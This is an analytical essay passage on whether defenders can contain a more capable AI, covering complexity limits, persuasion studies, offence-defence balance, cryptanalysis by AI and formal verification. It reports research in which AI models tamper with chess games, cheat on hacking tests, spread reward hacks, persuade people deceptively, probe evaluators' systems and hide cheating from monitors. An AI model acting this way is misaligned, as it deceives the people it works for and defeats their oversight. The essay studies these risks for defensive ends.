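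Computational hardness may also help aided defenders. If it turns a thousandfold advantage in computing into a modest advantage in planning, defenders with weaker tools needn't fall hopelessly behind. Ten extra moves of lookahead might change nothing in a game that both sides already play almost perfectly. Defenders lose this benefit if the AI finds a better algorithm that lets it skip work they still have to do.

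### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI has found such algorithms. The most striking case concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The conditions involve *n* variables, each either true or false. Each condition lists three options, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and at least one of them must hold. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, but the obvious way to find one is to try all 2^*n* combinations. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems in scheduling, design and planning.

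NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check in this way, and P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. No one knows whether the two are the same. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. If it is true, better algorithms might make *c* smaller but could never remove the exponential growth.

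Researchers built many other results on this hypothesis and a stronger version of it. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) discussed the strong version together with the unique games conjecture. Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI had proved one of the two and refuted the other.

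OpenAI announced the refutation in late October 2026, with a proof that a computer had checked. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly like

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *C* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. The strong version of the hypothesis fails as well, because it implies the ordinary one. Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central idea without human input. Researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

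The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. Suppose *C* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For a problem with a million variables, log *n* is about 19.9, and the fraction is

4.32/4.46 ≈ 0.97

The algorithm would then take about 2^(0.97*n*) steps, hardly better than trying every combination. An older algorithm takes about 2^(0.39*n*). On these assumptions, the new one would be faster only once *n* reached about 10¹⁶⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A smaller constant would lower that threshold, but the example shows that an algorithm can overturn a theory without being useful in practice.

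Engineers who need to solve such problems use a different method, called conflict-driven clause learning. A program guesses the values of some variables and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the combination of guesses responsible and adds a condition that rules it out. The worst-case running time is still terrible, but such programs routinely solve industrial problems with huge numbers of variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them in practice. He also says that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of examples of things a proof that P = NP would let us do that we can't already do by other means.

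The refutation probably gives an AI attacker no new practical power, but it weakens a common reason for believing in limits of this kind. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier on why people believed several hardness conjectures. The first reason given for each is that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, with the caveat that this "is not mathematical evidence". Failed attempts by humans are even weaker evidence about what an AI could find.

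### Proved limits and conjectured ones

AI has also proved new limits. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and columns, takes about *n*³ steps by the method taught in schools. By August 2026, faster methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and in October OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved this exponent to be the lowest possible for circuits that use ordinary arithmetic. The blogger had expected either a further improvement or a long wait, and had never considered a proof of optimality. Also in November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

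| Claim | Status in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chess on boards of any size needs exponential time | Proved in 1981 | Guaranteed perfect play from every position |
| Planning with hidden information and no deadline is undecidable | Proved in 1999 | A single method that works for every such problem |
| Unique games conjecture | Proved in October 2026 | Guaranteed approximations, if P ≠ NP |
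| No arithmetic circuit can beat an exponent of 2.25 for multiplying tables | Proved in November 2026 | Speed on very large tables |
| P ≠ NP | Open | Polynomial-time solutions to every problem with easily checked answers |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted in October 2026 | Nothing |

OpenAI's AI didn't solve every problem it was given, and the October release covered fewer than 10% of them. Fortnow saw nothing in the release that brought P versus NP closer to an answer. By November he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still thought P versus NP needed new techniques that AI wouldn't find on its own.

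Anyone relying on an AI being unable to compute something should therefore check whether the limit is proved and whether it covers the case at hand. The proved limits in the table mostly concern solving every problem of a certain type, including the hardest, while an attacker can look for an easy case. Defenders can sometimes set attackers a deliberately hard problem, as designers of encryption do, but they can rarely do this for the rest of a computer network or the people who run it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show whether the particular problem an attacker had to solve was hard.

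## Winning by stepping outside the rules

A limit on how well a game can be played protects the weaker side only if the stronger side has to stay within that game. A player who can't win at chess on the board might bribe the referee, which is one of the tricks Arbital lists for real-world chess. Similarly, even if nobody can break a cipher, a thief could talk its owner out of the key.

### How often AI systems cheat

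In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, which was far too strong for them. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its attempts and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work. But o1-preview won by tampering in only 6% of its games, and R1 never did.

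Cheating can raise a system's results well above what it achieves honestly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and checked every run. On average the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The true gain from cheating may be smaller than this difference, because the models might have solved some of those exercises honestly if they had kept trying.

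Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that they generally did, using programming tasks that no one could complete honestly, so any pass meant cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend with capability in its own hacking tests, although every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the difference between models to how their developers trained them.

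The newest figures also suggest that training matters a great deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so rates varied almost eightfold even within one company.

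A low rate can still matter when a system does a lot of work. If GPT-6.2 Astra carried out 100 tasks like those in the test, and the runs were independent, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

### Persuasion as a way round a defence

An AI system that can't break through a technical defence might persuade someone to let it in. Barak and Edelman doubted that extra intelligence would help much with this, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. Several large experiments have since tested parts of these claims.

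In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

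These results give Barak and Edelman some support. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, gaining another 10 points would take

10^(10/1.59) ≈ 2 million

times as much computing power. But size isn't the only way to improve a model. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different further training. Information about the person they were talking to helped the models very little, adding less than half a point. An AI therefore doesn't need to work out each person's weak spots, or simulate their brain, to change their mind.

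*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The newer models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did much better. The table compares these newer models with five groups of humans, giving effects in points on the same kind of scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

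| Human persuaders | Humans' effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were a strong test. They included four world champions, chose the issues, and had about eight hours of paid preparation and a chance to win £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 debaters and online workers clearly did better than the AI's average.

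The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached group disappeared. So the slowness of humans, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought unimportant in most work, evidently matters in written argument. But the result suggests that the AI didn't understand people any better than the debaters did. It won by making about three times as many factual claims as it could at human speed, and there is a limit to how many claims people will read.

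Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the people the researchers could contact again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. A single conversation is therefore a poor way to gain lasting influence over someone, but an intruder who wants a password needs the other person to agree for only a few minutes.

### Getting people to act

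Opinions are also an imperfect guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but that the AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. In the 2026 comparison with experts, people who had talked to an AI gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave only 7p more. These results hardly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though, because neither action requires people to give up much.

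*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers. They were paired with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money by persuading them, and the persuader sometimes had to argue for the wrong answer. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. This fell to 62% when a human tried to mislead them and 55% when Claude did. Like most frauds, Claude's deception cost people money by convincing them that a bad choice was a good one.

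Claude's advantage over humans shrank as the people it was trying to persuade gained practice. It started about 13 points ahead and lost about a point with each question, leaving it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments became noticeably less willing to follow it afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over humans.

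The human persuaders in the quiz had no special training, and the quiz takers had little to lose. The 2026 study used experts, but no one was asked to do anything harmful to themselves. So none of these experiments tests the version of the prediction that matters most for defence, that an AI could outdo a professional fraudster at getting a careful employee to risk their job.

### Referees, opponents and penalties

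When the smarter side steps outside the rules of a game, the weaker side can do so too. A person who is losing to a chess computer can unplug it, and a player who draws a gun at a tournament must face the police as well as the opponent. The smarter side may therefore face more opponents and heavier penalties than it did within the rules.

Barak and Edelman observe that societies restrain criminals partly by prevention, such as locks, and partly by deterrence, and they see no reason to assume that both would fail against AI. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest similar measures from other kinds of engineering. For example, a company can give each AI system access only to what its task requires, install automatic cut-offs, and make important actions reversible.

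Suppose a player has a 5% chance of winning fairly. If it cheats, the referee catches it nine times out of ten, and otherwise it wins. If the only penalty is losing the game, cheating is still the better choice, because it wins 10% of the time. Now count a win as 1, a loss as 0 and getting caught as −*P*. Cheating pays only if

0.1 − 0.9*P* > 0.05

which means that *P* must be less than about 0.06. A penalty only slightly worse than losing is therefore enough to deter this player, as long as it has something to lose.

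Warnings reduce cheating by current models but don't eliminate it. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and said that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The threat was also weak under the calculation above, because a model that couldn't solve an exercise would fail it anyway.

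Defenders also gain a lot if no single person can hand over control of a system. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any particular employee to help it, and each employee decides independently. If any one of 100 employees could let it in, it would almost certainly find someone willing. If it needed three specific people to agree, its chance would be one in a thousand. A more persuasive AI with a 15% chance per person would still succeed only about 0.3% of the time, and every employee who refused could report it. The arrangement would be much weaker if the three trusted each other's judgment, because the first to be convinced might help convince the others.

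Referees have limits too. AISI found that asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable, and that models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. Rejecting a cheat also doesn't always stop it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on more than 20,000 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A referee in such a team would have to hide rejected work from the other agents as well as refuse it.

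### Cheating that nobody notices

So far, the wider game seems to constrain systems that are only modestly more capable than their overseers, or more capable in some ways and less in others. Their cheating is often clumsy. In one AISI test that a setup mistake had made impossible, a model tried so persistently to reach the institute's own systems that it set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. This is some evidence that AI systems, at least at their present level, won't wait for a good opportunity. But AI agents have already got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so it doesn't show that defenders can relax.

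The abilities that make a much more capable system harder to beat might also make its cheating harder to detect. Testers can count only the cheating they recognise, and AISI describes its figures as minimums. It says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results, but it wouldn't know about any cheating it had missed. AISI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. A very low rate of observed cheating could then mean either that a system was honest or that it had become good at hiding its cheating.

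The persuasion results are also hard to extend to a much larger gap in intelligence. The trend with computing power suggests slow gains, but the models tested all used roughly the same approach, and a far more intelligent system might find a better one. The experiments also used conversations between strangers. In their comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader knows, and that nobody has established whether repeated conversations make the effects last. An AI assistant that had given an employee good advice every day for two years would already have a great deal of that person's trust, and might need to mislead them only once.

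## When defending is cheaper than attacking

In some contests, a small amount spent on defence forces the attacker to spend enormously more. A far more capable AI system could still lose such a contest if its extra skill were worth less than the difference in cost. In other contests, attacking is cheaper. For example, an AI assistant that has spent two years earning an employee's trust is a cheap way into a company, while keeping every employee suspicious of helpful messages would be expensive.

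Political scientists call this relationship the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes 3 million dollars to overcome defences that cost 1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

In his 1978 article on the subject, Robert Jervis also asked how much a side gains by striking first. This can matter even when attack and defence cost the same. If both sides park their bombers in the open, for example, each has a reason to attack early, because the side that waits may lose its bombers on the ground. Many European leaders badly misjudged the balance between attack and defence in 1914. They expected a short war that would reward the attacker, but machine guns and trenches gave the defenders an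 overwhelming advantage.

### How the balance shifts as spending grows

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the outcome of many contests depends on how much both sides spend in total, as well as on the ratio between them. Extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, so doubling both budgets can change the outcome even if the ratio stays at 3 to 1.

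Their simplest example is an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossings, no more than 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each, and the attacker loses two soldiers to each defender. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends its whole force to one crossing, loses 200 to the 100 defenders there, and gets 800 through. With 2,000 on each side, it attacks two crossings and gets 1,200 through. With 4,000 on each side, only 800 get through, and with 5,000, none do, because every crossing now has 500 defenders.

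Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*, the attacker can expect to be left with

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender fixes | Left for an attacker who makes the same effort | Left for an attacker who makes four times the effort |
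|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 36 |
| 25 | 19 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom rows, the attacker's effort hardly matters. Even an attacker who could find all 100 flaws could use only those the defender had missed. This is probably the best reason to think that a defence could hold against an opponent of any intelligence. The defenders would have to be thorough, but they wouldn't have to be as clever as the attacker.

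But defenders may not be able to search that thoroughly, because programmers keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favour defence decisively only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. In their model, every flaw is also equally easy to find. If five of the 100 were too subtle for the defender's tools, a more capable attacker would always have those five left, however much the defender spent. However, two sides using similar AI tools would tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who can fix the flaws that both have found.

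### One open door in a thousand

An attacker often needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 1,000 entry points, such as servers, laptops and staff accounts, and each has a probability of 0.001 of being open to attack. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is open is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the company makes every entry point 100 times safer, so that each is open with probability 0.00001, the chance that at least one is open falls to 1%. Making half of them perfectly safe and leaving the rest unchanged would only reduce it to 39%. The defender therefore has to secure every entry point well, which large organisations find hard.

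Greater capability helps an attacker most when the defences are mediocre. A burglar who has time to try 50 of the original entry points finds an open one about 5% of the time. An AI that can try all 1,000 succeeds 63% of the time, even though it is no better at opening doors. Against the improved defences, the AI succeeds only 1% of the time.

A second barrier behind the first helps for the same reason that requiring three employees to agree does, as long as the two barriers share no weaknesses. Computer networks often don't meet this condition, because the same program may run on hundreds of machines and a single flaw can let an attacker into all of them.

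### Long keys

Cryptography is the clearest case of cheap defence. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker who knows nothing about the key can only try every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, trying every 64-bit key takes

2⁶⁴/10¹⁸ ≈ 18 seconds

and trying every 128-bit key takes about 10¹³ years, or roughly 700 times the age of the universe. An attacker who built a computer a thousand times faster would cancel out only ten bits.

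A longer key takes the defender little extra computation. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. So about 40% more work for the defender multiplies the work of a blind search by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, a ratio that nothing in Lanchester's laws or odds chess comes close to.

But a clever attacker can avoid a blind search by stealing the key, exploiting a mistake in the program that uses it, or finding a pattern in the cipher that makes most guesses unnecessary.

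### How a better method removes the margin

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let people check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who didn't specialize in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly 100,000 dollars.

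HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one. Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected cost of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a saving of

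2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) says in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the attack runs in a few hours against that version, which HAWK's designers had offered as a challenge. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Green is mainly concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only more thorough work with tools that everybody in the field already knew.

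The attack generally halves the effective length of HAWK's keys, roughly speaking. A method that did this to a 128-bit key would cut the attacker's search from 10¹³ years to 18 seconds. The defender can restore the margin by doubling the key length, because the time the attack takes still grows exponentially with it. For HAWK, however, doubling the key length removed the reason for using it, which was its greater efficiency than its rivals.

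Mythos made much less progress against AES. It sped up the best known attack on a weakened version (7 rounds instead of 10) by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take over a million years at 10¹⁸ messages a second. Green thinks ciphers like AES will hold up better because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, gives a more intelligent attacker more to find because it needs a neat mathematical structure with a trapdoor in it. Mathematicians know only a handful of suitable structures.

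A longer key adds less protection when an attacker can exploit the mathematical structure of the encryption system. RSA, an older public-key system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. According to *New RSA number factored*, an 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

### The warnings of December 2026

HAWK wasn't in use, so its failure harmed nobody. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept the methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

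Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. The engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the problem lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used in public-key cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The New York Times later reported that elliptic-curve cryptography was the weak point and that Anthropic had known since at least October (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*).

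Encrypted systems stay easier to defend than to attack only as long as nobody finds a better method of attack. Public-key systems rest on problems that people believe to be hard, just as many results in complexity theory rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis before AI refuted it. The defenders were fortunate that companies willing to warn them found the weakness, because a hostile system that found it first would have had every reason to keep it secret.

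Replacing a cipher may also take much longer than breaking it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to new ciphers in the first half of 2027, while the US government's deadline for federal agencies is 2030. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA's advice puts as much stress on being able to replace cryptography as on how strong it is. Even a quick replacement doesn't protect old messages, because spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If an organisation needs three years to change its systems and its secrets matter for ten, a break at any time in the next 13 years will expose something that still matters.

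Defenders can use two encryption schemes at once, so that an attacker must break both. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, typically paired with an older method. Anthropic has found a way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM too, but the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The pairing is less reassuring while the older method is the one in doubt.

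### A cipher that intelligence can't break

The security of the one-time pad, a type of cipher, doesn't depend on any problem being hard. The two parties use a random key as long as the message, and they use each key only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this cipher is perfectly secret.

A three-letter message shows why. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a key number to each letter of the message, starting again from A after Z. With the key 3, 19, 8, the message YES becomes BXA. With the key 14, 23, 2, the message NAY also becomes BXA. Every other three-letter message has a key that produces BXA too, and all 17,576 keys are equally likely because the sender chose the key at random. Someone who intercepts BXA therefore learns only the message's length. A superintelligence that tried every key would get a list of every possible three-letter message.

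The proof holds only if the key is random, secret and never reused. Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. The two parties must also exchange a key as long as all the messages they will ever send, which makes the method impractical for most internet traffic. An intruder who has taken over the recipient's computer can still read a message after it is decrypted.

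### Proving that a program is correct

Most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in programs, including programs that use good ciphers. Testing finds many of these mistakes but can't show that none remain. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so testing them all would take as long as searching for a 128-bit key. In formal verification, engineers instead write a precise specification of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every input. A computer then checks each step of the proof.

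The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of code met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, not counting work on general tools. If a person-year costs 200,000 dollars, the proof cost about 250 dollars per line of code, which explains why few companies have done the same.

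DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach on vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. The engineers left some parts of each系统 unverified and used seL4 to isolate them from the parts that kept the vehicle under control. In one test, the organisers gave professional hackers access to part of the computer system on Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. In six weeks of attacks, the hackers couldn't break through to the flight controls.

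Most software does much worse, and the result shows how verification can ease the weakest-link problem. If a verified barrier holds, a flaw in the camera software no longer gives an attacker control of the helicopter. But the hackers were human, and a more capable attacker might have looked harder for something the proof didn't cover.

### What a proof leaves out

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to extend this method to AI safety. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, argues that harm from a superintelligent adversary has to be physically impossible, because trying to prevent it isn't enough. Even the most powerful AI can't prove a falsehood, and in a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a post on the site LessWrong, Omohundro calls mathematical proof and the laws of physics the only absolute guarantees available.

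An AI doesn't have to prove a falsehood to get past a proof, though. It can look for a difference between the real system and the one in the proof. For example, programmers often search a sorted list by checking the middle entry, whose position they calculated for decades as (low + high)/2. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But in many programs the largest whole number is 2,147,483,647, and larger results wrap round to negative ones. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, the program computes

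(3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296)/2 = −597,483,648

and looks for an entry that doesn't exist. A proof that used ordinary arithmetic would be valid and would miss the error.

The original seL4 proof likewise assumed that the hardware worked as described and that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secrets and that no proof about software alone could have ruled out.

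Specifications are a harder problem. "The camera can't send commands to the engine" is easy to state precisely, but nobody knows how to write "this system will never help to cause a pandemic" in a form that a computer could check. That would require a model of biology and of everything people might do with the system's answers. In a reply that Downes quotes, Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with easier problems that people can specify well, such as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. This seems like the right way to start, but it means that proofs won't protect people from the harms that are hardest to define. Persuasion is one of these, since an employee can be persuaded to open a lock that has been proven secure.

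### Cheaper proofs

Verification is getting easier because AI can now write much of the proof. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk with the same title, reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems could also write new programs together with proofs that the programs met a given specification, succeeding 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. By late 2026, AI was producing machine-checked proofs of major results in mathematics, so writing proofs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle to verification.

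Progress in AI-written formal proofs helps the weaker side more than most AI progress does, because defenders don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof. Tegmark says a program of about 300 lines is enough to check one, and a person can read a program that short. The check works equally well whether the proof came from a loyal assistant or a hostile superintelligence. Barak and Edelman argued that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, and formal proof is an especially clear example.

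Someone still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. Green points out that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is worded, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert. Checking takes even longer without a machine-checked proof. Mythos found its AES attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Martin reports that for the lattice results Anthropic published in November 2026, the company left AI models to compare the formal statements with the papers. Defenders who did the same with a security specification would lose some of the benefit, since an AI trying to leave itself a way in could put the gap in the specification instead of the proof.

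### Submarines

Nuclear weapons are a physical example of a cheap way to discourage attack, although they work by threatening retaliation, not by stopping the attack itself. A second-strike force can survive a surprise attack and hit back. Missile submarines are the hardest part of it to destroy because they can hide in the open ocean for months. The United States has 14, and Britain, with only four, keeps at least one at sea at all times.

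The weakest-link problem now works against the attacker, who has to destroy every submarine. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it will sink all ten only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the time. To be 99% sure, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. A single American submarine that survived could fire up to 20 missiles, each carrying several warheads.

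A submarine moving at 10 km an hour can be anywhere within 5 km of its last known position by the time a missile has flown for half an hour. After a day, it can be anywhere within 240 km, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. An attacker would therefore have to track every submarine almost continuously and be ready to strike them all at the same time.

AI might let a state neutralize a rival's nuclear-armed submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and other sensors to find them, or by attacking the networks that carry orders to their crews. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a state close to building superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project for fear of being dominated. Those rivals would have less reason to panic if they were sure their submarines would survive. Sam Winter-Levy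 and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that August, doubted that AI would end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would need extraordinary confidence that it could prevent any serious retaliation.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more convincing about the near future than about a very large lead in AI. A new way of detecting submarines would probably work against all of them, so the calculation above, which treats each submarine separately, may make the force look safer than it is. An attacker could also practise tracking unnoticed in peacetime. But it couldn't rehearse sinking every submarine at once, and their owner can respond to better sensors with decoys and quieter engines. Missile defence is unlikely to protect the attacker from the submarines it missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that extra spending on missile defence eventually favours the defender the way it does on a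 border, and the retaliating side can always aim more missiles at the same city.

All of this concerns one government attacking another. Governments fear retaliation because they have cities to lose, but an AI system acting on its own might have none. If it had copies elsewhere, a threat to destroy it could also deter it much less. If it were running in data centres in a dozen countries, including the defender's own, a submarine crew would have no useful target for retaliation.

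## Whether stronger AI favours cyber attackers or defenders

Few organisations run verified software like seL4. Most depend on ordinary programs with an unknown number of flaws, some on machines that nobody has updated for years, and their employees log in with passwords that someone could steal. AI can search all of this for a way in. The owners can run the same search and fix the flaws they find, but this protects them only if they do so before attackers exploit them.

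### Arguments on each side

Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, then asked how AI might change each. Lohn identified 44 expected effects that point in different directions, and concluded that no single answer covers the whole field.

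The oldest argument for attackers is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. *Tipping the Scales* (Caleb Withers, Center for a New American Security, 2025) adds that the most capable AI models are becoming more expensive to run. Suppose it costs $10,000 to search one program thoroughly for flaws. A company that uses 500 programs would spend $5 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick one and spend $10,000. But if a million customers use the same program, its maker can check it once, at a cost of one cent per customer, and send everyone the fix. So high running costs hurt defenders most when they protect software that nobody else uses.

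Defenders usually put several imperfect barriers in a row and hope an intruder will give up or get noticed at one of them. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises Lohn's concern that AI could undermine this strategy by adapting to each barrier and attacking on a large scale.

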